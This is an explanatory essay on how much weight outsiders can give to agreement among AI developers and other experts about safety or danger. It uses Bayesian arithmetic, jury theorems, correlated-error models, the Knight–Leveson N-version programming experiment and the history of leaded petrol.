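# When agreement among AI developers about safety or danger counts as evidence

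## What agreement among developers can tell an outsider

Most people who need a view on the risks of a technology cannot check the technical claims, so they rely on people who can. Its developers, the people and companies that build it, are often the best informed, but they also have the most to gain or lose from what everyone else believes. How much weight their agreement deserves is a question for probability theory and for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from one another.

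Suppose every company that builds a certain kind of AI system tells a regulator that the system is safe enough to release. This is optimistic agreement. The regulator could treat it as the verdict of the people who know the system best, or could object that companies with something to sell would have said it anyway. In pessimistic agreement, every company instead calls the system seriously dangerous. This seems like stronger evidence because it appears to go against the companies' interest, but a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is or invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

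Real agreement is seldom complete. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* distinguishes unanimity, where virtually no relevant expert dissents, from consensus, where a large majority accepts a claim but some experts reject it or are unsure. There is not even a consensus about AI's gravest risks. The page *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, with Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who hold the opposite view. It still makes sense to start with the two pure cases, because their arithmetic is easiest.

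### How far testimony should move an estimate

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds: a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose an outsider thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and then all its developers announce that it is. The outsider estimates that the chance of them all saying this would be 60% if the system were dangerous and 10% if it were not. The warning is six times as likely if the system is dangerous, so the odds of danger rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. If the developers had been equally likely to issue the warning either way, the estimate would stay at 20%, however many of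 them signed it.

Agreement that a system is safe works the same way, but it usually changes an outsider's estimate less. Suppose developers would all call a safe system safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. Their agreement would then lower the outsider's estimate that the system is dangerous from 20% to only about 17%. When reassurance is this routine, it is much more informative if at least one developer fails to join in. That would happen 5% of the time with a safe system and 20% of the time with a dangerous one, a ratio of 4, so it would raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to 50%.

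### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied a group voting on a question with one right answer. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, has two conditions. Competence requires that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is greater than one half. Independence requires that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows, and approaches certainty.

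If eleven voters are each independently right 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure rises to about 98%. The voters' competence matters, because if eleven voters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority will be right only 25% of the time.

Unanimity looks like even stronger evidence. If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, each vote contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and eleven matching votes together contribute 1.5¹¹, or about 86. But all eleven would be right together on only about one question in 276. An outsider who finds unanimity on a hard question therefore has reason to ask what produced it, because independent, moderately competent judges hardly ever all agree.

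### Four explanations of unanimity

Developers can agree for several reasons, and real cases combine them. Ideally, they agree because they can find the right answer, either because the question is easier than it looked or because they are better at answering it than the outsider supposed. But they may also agree because they share evidence or methods, because they copy one another, or because someone selected or paid the group to agree.

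Experts can share evidence without any contact with each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the voters may have heard the same witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, and its examples range from shared evidence and shared methods to noise or heat in the room. When shared evidence is misleading, it misleads everyone who relies on it. A more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem allows for this. In that version, the reliability of even a very large group levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points to the right answer. If the field's standard test misleads in 15 cases out of 100, a group of experts who all rely on it will not get much beyond 85% reliability, however large the group is. The next section gives the formulas for partial correlation.

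Copying is the case that the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once an outsider knows that expert X accepts a claim, expert Y's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y accepts it, given that X does and it is false).

A blind follower always agrees with X, whether X is right or wrong, so the second opinion adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases, because the two probabilities cancel. To add evidence, Y needs some chance of catching X's mistake, either by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by hearing X's reasons and testing them against objections X never considered. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof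 depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If people tend to pick gurus with good records, the size of the following is some evidence about the guru, even though no follower has examined the claim.

Copying happens in science too. Early in the twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and several colleagues then reported seeing it. N-rays do not exist, and Dellsén attributes the spread of belief in them to Blondlot's standing.

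Money can produce agreement even among people who don't copy one another. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not establish dishonesty, since companies may simply pay for trials of the drugs they expect to succeed. The effect for a reader of the company reports is much the same, because those reports were going to reach favourable conclusions anyway.

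Selection can make agreement among developers uninformative even when every developer is honest. Suppose 100 engineers have the skills to build a system, and 70 of them will think it dangerous if it is, while 20 will think so even if it is safe. Everyone who thinks it dangerous declines to build it. A journalist who interviews the builders will find that all of them call the system safe, whether there are 30 of them because it is dangerous or 80 because it is safe. Because the builders would be unanimous in either case, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, even though each engineer judged independently and had at least a 70% chance of being right. The number of engineers who declined would distinguish the two cases. If one in ten of the worried engineers joins anyway, 7 of 37 builders dissent when the system is dangerous and 2 of 82 when it is safe, so counting dissenters recovers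 some of the lost evidence.

The same filter can favour alarm. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, points out that people enter a field partly because they already accept its premises, so those who have thought longest about transformative AI will tend to be those who took the risk seriously to begin with. It compares them to philosophers of religion, 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. That gap could partly reflect what people learn from studying the arguments. But this doesn't undermine the essay's main point, that even perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs will come across different evidence and choose their fields accordingly.

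When pressure may have produced an agreement, a little dissent can strengthen the majority's case. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* starts from a Talmudic rule that acquits the accused if the court convicts unanimously. It models a panel that has some probability of being captured, meaning that it would return a unanimous verdict whatever the facts. For the eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, a 1% chance of capture lowers the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote from 86 to about 1.4, because voters this unreliable are less likely to agree unanimously on their own than to be captured. A vote of ten to one keeps a ratio of 38, because a captured panel would not have split.

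Dellsén gets a similar result for conformity. In an example with 100 experts and a 1% chance that most of them merely followed the majority, the claim gains most support when 95 accept it, and agreement by all 100 supports it about as well as agreement by 86. Neither result is a reason to suspect everything that experts agree on. Dellsén excludes matters such as the shape of the Earth, where nobody has reason to think the experts fallible, and Dewan notes that someone who packs a panel only to win the majority will leave dissenters in place. Dissent is also still evidence against the claim. *Informative Jury Disagreement* (2026) treats a dissenting vote as both a direct sign of innocence and an indirect sign that the jurors did not herd.

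### How a novice can judge experts

All this assumes that the outsider can estimate how competent and how independent the experts are. Goldman mainly asks whether a novice can do that, and in particular whether a novice facing two experts who disagree can have good reason to trust one over the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of further experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

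A novice usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument. At most, they can notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other does not, but this may show only that the first side has the better debater. Credentials come from other experts in the same field, so they are another form of agreement. An expert's interests are comparatively easy to discover, but a novice will find it hard to see a bias shared by a whole discipline.

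Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because claims that only specialists can assess today often become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes, anyone in the right town can see whether it happens. A forecaster who has been right many times about such things has earned some trust in the next forecast. Forecasters may have no such record with a new technology, and by the time everyone can check a forecast about a catastrophe, it is too late to use the result.

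Developers' track records are mostly in building things. Goldman distinguishes skilled performers, such as violinists and billiards players, from cognitive experts, who hold a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and can use it to answer new questions, though the line between them is not sharp. An engineer finds out within hours whether a program runs, but its effects on employment or the security of a power grid may take years to emerge, and they depend on employers, governments and criminals whom the engineer has never studied. Someone replying to the forum question *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that AI researchers work on making progress locally, not on forecasting global progress and its effects. Karanam, whose team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their worries, likewise says the value of their views lies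 "not in their predictive power" but in what they show about how people close to the technology perceive its risks.

### Expert judgement in safety analysis

Safety engineers have long had to rely on judgement, because major accidents are too rare for past statistics to settle the risk. After reviewing evidence from several disciplines, Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms". For example, an engineer who works out whether a loaded beam will hold is applying a few physical laws within one domain. Experts have less of an advantage when nobody is sure what belongs in the model. Rae and Alexander's own example is the difference between predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature and predicting how the international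 community will respond.

Experience makes experts better at judging risk only if it comes with feedback. Insurance underwriters regularly see data on mortality risks, yet one study found them only slightly better than lay people at estimating those risks. Experts lose their advantage when nobody yet knows the answer, though they give narrower ranges than lay people. For some safety-critical systems, the target failure rates are too low for anyone to demonstrate. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert's probability for such a system is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it. A developer's statement that a system is safe may often be the same kind of endorsement. It is useful as a report on the care that went into the work, but a careful process can miss a hazard nobody thought of.

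When the true value lies somewhere between the experts' estimates, their average will be closer to it, on average, than an estimate picked at random. The average has no such advantage if the estimates are all too high or all too low. Rae and Alexander warn that an outsider who tries to correct for bias without knowing whether the estimates are biased, or in which direction, can make the error much larger.

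### Agreement on a fact, a probability or a recommendation

What the developers agree on matters as much as how many of them agree. "This model completed the hacking task in our test" is a factual claim, close to their daily work, and an outsider with access could rerun the test. "There is a 10% chance that such models will cause a disaster within ten years" is a probability, and it depends on things that developers are less good at forecasting. Vague wording makes agreement about probabilities look firmer than it is, since people attach very different numbers to a phrase like "medium likelihood".

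A recommendation such as "Governments should require safety tests" depends on a judgement about costs and values as well as an estimate of the danger, so people with very different estimates can agree on it. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would halve the chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The test is worth the money to anyone who puts that chance above 0.2%, so an expert who says 1% and one who says 50% would both recommend it. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI labs, academia and civil society for practices such as risk assessments before release and outside audits. This is good evidence that the practices look worthwhile across a range of views, but weak evidence of how large those experts think the danger is. Two people can also share an estimate of 5% and disagree about whether to go ahead because they value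 the benefits differently, and technical expertise gives no special authority on how to value them.

Outsiders can respond to agreement among experts in three broad ways. In naive deference, they accept the shared view as if each expert's opinion were independent. In contrarian discounting, they ignore the shared view or adopt its opposite because of the experts' motives or conformity. In structured disagreement, they use procedures that collect separate judgements, make opponents state their reasons and identify what would change their minds.

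## How shared errors reduce the weight of a unanimous panel

A panel of experts who share data, methods or training provides more evidence than one expert but less than the same number of independent experts. It provides less evidence the more their errors are correlated, meaning the more they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of times a year that a machine will fail. Let σ² be the variance of each expert's error, a standard measure of how large it tends to be, and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. Each error then has a shared part, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². When an outsider averages the estimates, the private parts tend to cancel but the shared part stays, so the error variance of the average is

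rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts who would carry the same information as the actual panel:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). If r, the correlation between the experts' errors, is 0, every member of the panel counts as an independent expert. If r is 1, the whole panel counts as one. With r = 0.2, ten experts count as about 3.6 independent ones and 100 experts as about 4.8. The effective number approaches 1/r as the panel grows, so in this example it never exceeds 5. Clemen and Winkler describe such ceilings as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein say in *How Many Forecasters Do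 You Really Have?* (1991) that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Here, an eleventh expert raises the effective number from 3.57 to 3.67.

Estimating r is hard. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects some measured correlations between experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic models found 0.82 to 0.96. With r = 0.60 in the formula, the thirteen *Time* forecasters would count as 1.6 experts. That is probably too low, because these correlations are between forecasts rather than errors, and good forecasts are similar partly because they all follow the truth.

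Broomell and Budescu also model where the correlation comes from. In their model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the available indicators plus random error. Experts will give similar answers if they weight the indicators alike, or if they use different indicators that tend to move together. So if a system that does well on one set of test questions usually does well on another, two AI companies that use different sets may have less independent evidence than it seems.

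For the same reason, adding a less accurate expert to a panel can improve it more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose an expert's forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with outcomes. If a second expert is equally accurate but their forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with the first expert's, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.63 with outcomes. If the second expert's forecasts instead have a correlation of only 0.5 with outcomes but 0.3 with the first expert's, the average has a correlation of 0.68 with outcomes.

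### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by teams working separately would have independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given programs will both fail on only one input in a million.

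In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at one American university and eighteen at another, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated test cases, and they used a different 200 for each program so that a common set would not filter out common mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

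Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. The gap was wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

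The shared mistakes came from the problem and had little to do with where the students worked, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the middle-numbered point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave similar answers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

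Knight and Leveson suggest that programs may share errors because compilers and routine testing catch the idiosyncratic mistakes, leaving mostly those that many people make. Peer review could have the same effect on a scientific field, making each expert more reliable but the remaining errors more strongly correlated than before.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson do not conclude that multiple versions are useless. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same case, so a majority of all 27 would have been right on all million cases. But the calculation of how much safety the extra versions added was wrong, and for the most critical systems that calculation may be impossible to check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high levels of reliability, no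 experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently. An outsider has the same difficulty with expert judgements about rare catastrophes, because there are too few outcomes to measure how often the experts are wrong together.

The question has become practical again because AI can now write programs cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. If a single AI model writes them all, the versions are less independent than the students' programs were.

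### When more agreement lowers confidence

In Clemen and Winkler's formula, each additional expert helps at least a little. But another expert may not help when the outsider doesn't know whether the experts are independent, because a long run of agreement also suggests that they are not.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) explain the effect of shared errors using a Roman pot dug up in Britain. The pot is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element. These contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made, and half of them are British.

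One positive result raises the probability that the pot is British from 50% to 70%, and five in a row raise it to 95%. Further positives lower it, to 90% after ten, 62% after twenty and 51% after thirty. An uncontaminated British pot would test positive twenty times in a row less than 0.1% of the time, while a contaminated pot would do so 12% of the time. So after twenty positives, contamination is the more likely explanation, and a contaminated pot's results are no evidence of where it was made.

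The police line-up calculation uses error rates from an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when the culprit was present. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a line of six about a 13% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%. More unanimous witnesses never raise it further, and with thirteen it falls to 52%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

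The same arithmetic supports the Talmudic rule against unanimous convictions. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, tried most capital cases with 23 judges and needed at least 13 votes to convict. Gunn and colleagues borrow estimates for modern juries, in which each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant 75% of the time and an innocent one 14% of the time. They assume that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, a defendant with 17 votes for conviction is more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. That probability drops to 79% with 22 votes and 59% with all 23. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the court's duty to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

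These curves depend on invented bias rates, and Gunn and colleagues say the exact shapes for the Sanhedrin are unlikely to be right, partly because the judges talked to one another. The curves are also based on all-or-nothing bias. If witnesses can be biased to different degrees, the result depends heavily on how common each degree is.

The effect of a shared failure also depends on what the failure is. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, a long run of positives would bring confidence in British origin to 80% rather than 50%, because contamination would itself be evidence of British origin. If the test still worked on contaminated pots, but less well, confidence would fall for a while and then rise back towards certainty. Experts who all rely on one imperfect source are often in one of these intermediate positions.

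### Four developers who all warn

Suppose four AI developers each judge whether the danger from a new kind of system is high. Each warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.3 if it is low. If they judge independently, four warnings have a likelihood ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 51. An outsider who initially put the chance of high danger at 5% should raise it to about 73%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a common cause would make all four warn whatever the danger. The cause could be an alarming paper they have all read, or a regulation that would suit them all. The probability of four warnings is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.528 if the danger is high, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 0.206 if it is low. The ratio falls to about 2.6, and the outsider's estimate rises only from 5% to about 12%.

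| Chance of a common cause | Likelihood ratio of four warnings | Estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 | 73% |
| 1% | 23 | 55% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 29% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 7% |

Even a 5% chance of a common cause removes more than four-fifths of the likelihood ratio. When the danger is low, four independent false alarms would occur only 0.8% of the time, so a small chance of a common cause is enough to make it the likelier explanation for four warnings. More warnings wouldn't help, because with a 20% chance of a common cause, even ten unanimous warnings have a ratio of only 1.4.

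One warning from a developer the outsider knows to be independent has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. That is slightly higher than the ratio for all four warnings together when the outsider sees a 20% chance of a shared error. Finding out how one developer reached its view can therefore be more useful than collecting three more statements.

A split panel would also be more informative than a unanimous one, because a split rules out this common cause, just as it rules out capture in Dewan's model. If three developers warn and one doesn't, the likelihood ratio is about 5.4 and the estimate rises to 22%, nearly twice the estimate after four warnings.

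The 20% is a guess about motives and shared influences, and people who guess differently will draw very different conclusions from the same warnings. The example also assumes that the common cause is equally likely whether the danger is high or low. That may be fair for a commercial motive, but shared evidence, such as an alarming test result, is presumably more likely if the system is dangerous. If the common cause has a 30% chance of arising when danger is high and a 10% chance when it is low, the ratio is about 5.5 and the estimate about 22%. Anyone who applies this to a real joint warning, such as the September 2026 call by AI company leaders for a slower pace, has to say which kind of common cause they suspect.

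### How a cascade hides the missing evidence

Developers who announce their verdicts one after another can end up unanimous without any outside cause. Suppose each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. The first developer reports what their test indicated. If the second developer's test gives the opposite result, there is one result on each side, and we assume they trust their own. But if the first two verdicts agree, a third developer whose test gives the opposite result has two results against one and should go along with the others. The fourth developer can tell that the third would have agreed whatever their test showed, so the third verdict adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone afterwards.

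This is an information cascade. A hundred developers may agree, but their verdicts reflect the results of only two tests, with a combined likelihood ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or about 5.4. If the first two verdicts agree, they are both wrong about 16% of the time, and later verdicts don't correct them. Each developer acted honestly and reasonably given what they knew, but the 98 unused test results would have settled the matter if everyone had published them.

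Social pressure further reduces the weight of a unanimous panel. Citing psychological research, Dellsén reports that people conform most when the majority is unanimous and much less once anyone dissents. A lone dissenter can therefore free others to say what they think.

### Why a consensus can outweigh unanimity

Dellsén's argument that some dissent can strengthen a majority's case depends on a hypothesis called Groupthink: once most experts had accepted a claim, virtually all the others accepted it uncritically. If Groupthink is true, an outsider who already knows that most experts accept the claim gets no further evidence for it from the size of the majority, because the remaining experts only copied the rest.

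Let E be the observed split of opinion and g the probability of Groupthink. The likelihood ratio of E is

[g × P(E if Groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(E if the claim is true and there is no Groupthink)]

÷ [g × P(E if Groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(E if the claim is false and there is no Groupthink)].

The Groupthink term is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so when it is large compared with the other terms, it moves the ratio towards 1.

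In Dellsén's example of 100 experts, 51 make up the known majority, and g, the probability of groupthink, is 1%. If the other 49 think for themselves, each accepts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If the claim is true, the most likely result is that 44 of the 49 accept it, for a total of 95, which happens about 18% of the time. All 49 accept it only about 0.6% of the time. Groupthink makes very large majorities more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel affected by groupthink ends with exactly 95 acceptances 5% of the time and with 100 acceptances 20% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then about 370 for 95 acceptances and about 4 for 100.

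Dellsén's figures also make agreement among 95 of 100 experts the strongest evidence, with agreement among all 100 counting the same as agreement among 86. Unanimity is weaker evidence because it looks too much like conformity. Agreement among 86 is weaker because a true claim would seldom leave as many as 14 independent experts unconvinced.

Dellsén proves three theorems about when consensus is the stronger evidence:

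- Suppose consensus and unanimity are equally likely under Groupthink, and equally likely when independent experts judge a false claim. Then consensus is stronger exactly when independent experts judging a true claim are more likely to reach consensus than unanimity.
- Suppose instead that independent experts are equally likely to reach either result, both with a true claim and with a false one, and that each result is more likely with a true claim. Then consensus is stronger exactly when Groupthink makes unanimity more likely than consensus.
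- Suppose that independent experts never reach either result on a false claim. Then consensus is stronger exactly when the ratio of its probability to that of unanimity is higher among independent experts judging a true claim than under Groupthink.

In the illustration above, the two ratios in the last theorem are about 32 and 0.25, so consensus is clearly stronger evidence than unanimity. It could be stronger even if Groupthink led to consensus more often than to unanimity, as long as the ratio of consensus to unanimity was higher among independent experts.

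One objection is that the theorems need unrealistic assumptions, such as a zero chance that independent experts agree on something false. Dellsén replies that the theorems still identify the factors that matter, and that in the example the chance is so small that setting it to zero makes no difference. Another objection is that lay people usually have some evidence besides the experts' opinions. Dellsén answers that the experts normally have that evidence too and can judge it better. A more practical difficulty is that the result depends on the dissent being genuine. If the members of a panel knew that 95 votes would persuade the public better than 100, they could arrange for five members to object, and the split would lose its value as evidence.

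Unanimity is still evidence for a claim, though it is weaker evidence than it looks and sometimes weaker than a split. In Dellsén's formula, the ratio stays above 1 as long as independent experts are more likely to agree unanimously on a true claim than on a false one. Gunn's pot never becomes more likely to be Italian than British, even after a thousand positive results. The outsider with a 20% suspicion still more than doubles their estimate after four warnings.

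Agreement counts against a claim only if the common cause is much more likely when the claim is false. If a common cause had a 60% chance of making all four developers warn when danger was low and only a 5% chance when it was high, their warnings would lower the outsider's estimate from 5% to about 4%. Someone who takes unanimity as a reason to believe the opposite therefore needs evidence of such a cause, not just evidence that the experts had a motive to agree.

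### What makes independence valuable

If shared errors are the problem, agreement seems bound to be more reliable when the experts are more independent. Dellsén tried to prove this in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), which calls an expert autonomous to the extent that other experts' verdicts do not directly influence the expert's own. An autonomous expert can listen to a colleague's arguments and judge them without taking the colleague's word. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion can set the first diagnosis aside and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if the doctor privately trusts the first diagnosis more.

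Dellsén's proof compares a more autonomous group of experts with a less autonomous one. It measures dependence by how much more often a group's members all accept a hypothesis than they would if their verdicts were independent. The proof assumes that each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the hypothesis, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true. Under these assumptions, the hypothesis is more likely to be true if the more autonomous group agrees on it than if the less autonomous group does.

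Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but rejects the second condition. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, all of its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. The proof therefore assumes the harm it was supposed to demonstrate.

Whether a more autonomous group's agreement is stronger evidence depends on which rate of agreement the two groups share. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a more autonomous group accepts it unanimously 40% of the time and a less autonomous group 50% of the time. If each group agrees on it in 60% of the cases where it is true, as Dellsén's condition allows, the hypothesis is 75% likely to be true when the more autonomous group agrees and 60% likely when the other group does. If each group instead agrees on it in 20% of the cases where it is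 false, the figures are 75% and 80%. The idea of dependence does not determine which comparison is right.

Dellsén answered Wright that the proof only concerns cases where both groups have already agreed, so it no longer matters whether dependent groups tend to reach correct agreement sooner. Wright replies that swapping the assumptions reverses the result in those cases too. The 2020 paper also offers a weaker condition, which lets the dependent group agree more often on truths as long as its extra dependence is large enough to outweigh this. Wright thinks this condition has much the same fault.

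Dependence between experts can help them reach the right answer. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some but not all of the alternatives to a hypothesis. If they explain their reasons to each other, they may eliminate the rest and correctly agree. Their verdicts are then statistically dependent, although neither accepted anything just because the other said it.

Wright's defence of autonomy starts from critical triangulation, the claim that, other things being equal, a group is less likely to accept a hypothesis in error if it examines the hypothesis from a wider range of relevant critical viewpoints. If Iris accepts the hypothesis just because Jill does, the group misses any objection that Iris's different training would have led her to notice. This supports a more modest conclusion than Dellsén's, that autonomous groups agree on falsehoods less often. For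 their agreement to be more reliable, autonomy must also reduce false agreement by a larger proportion than it reduces agreement overall. Wright considers this plausible if the extra viewpoints belong to genuine experts, but admits that other mechanisms may have the opposite effect.

On this account, autonomy is of little use among people who all think alike. Wright likens ten identical experts who never confer to one expert checking the same evidence ten times. A macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist would make a better panel for forecasting a policy's effect on unemployment than three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve. A panel of AI developers could likewise gain more from adding a specialist in power grids or labour markets than from adding another developer.

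Knight and Leveson's experiment supports the first half of this argument and complicates the second. Their programmers were clearly autonomous, and their errors still coincided. But their backgrounds also varied. Those who already had degrees had studied subjects including mathematics, astronomy, biology and management science, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Different backgrounds help only if they lead people to look for different errors, and when a problem has a few hard places, people from many backgrounds may make mistakes in the same ones.

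## Leaded petrol: industry reassurance that rested on one laboratory

From the 1920s to the 1960s, most American experts accepted that lead in petrol did not endanger the public. Nearly all the evidence came from one laboratory funded by the makers of the lead additive. The laboratory's most important error was to rely on comparison groups that had absorbed lead too, and critics objected to this from the start.

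### The additive and the first deaths

A petrol engine gets more work from its fuel if it compresses the fuel and air harder before the spark. In the engines of the time, higher compression made the fuel burn too fast, with a hammering sound called knock. On 9 December 1921, researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped it. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) shows that the researchers already knew of other remedies, including alcohol and benzene. But lead was cheap, at a penny per gallon of petrol treated. Company officials later told the government that there was no alternative.

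In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found that the official whose division would have tested this advised against it because the work might take a year, and recommended relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General then asked the manufacturers about the risk, Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that they had no experimental data. The companies were nevertheless confident that lead on the average street would be undetectable.

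Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, and by August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, the joint venture that sold the additive, tetraethyl lead, had the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. That October, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, five of the 49 men making the additive died and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, pointed out that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

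### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. They all agreed that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the workers who made it, but they disputed whether exhaust from leaded petrol would harm the public.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated how much lead people would inhale on busy streets if cars used leaded petrol. He calculated that the exhaust would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for every litre of carbon monoxide, and he already had measurements from New York showing that busy streets had about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of that air in ten hours would inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. An authority he cited thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.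 Henderson's estimate was an upper limit, because he assumed that all the lead left the engine. A month earlier, he had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

Hamilton argued that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country, and urged the companies to find another way to prevent engine knock. David Edsall of Harvard gave no weight to reports that nobody had fallen ill. He explained that many more people who work with lead dust develop vague ill health than recognisable lead poisoning, so the harm would be easy to miss.

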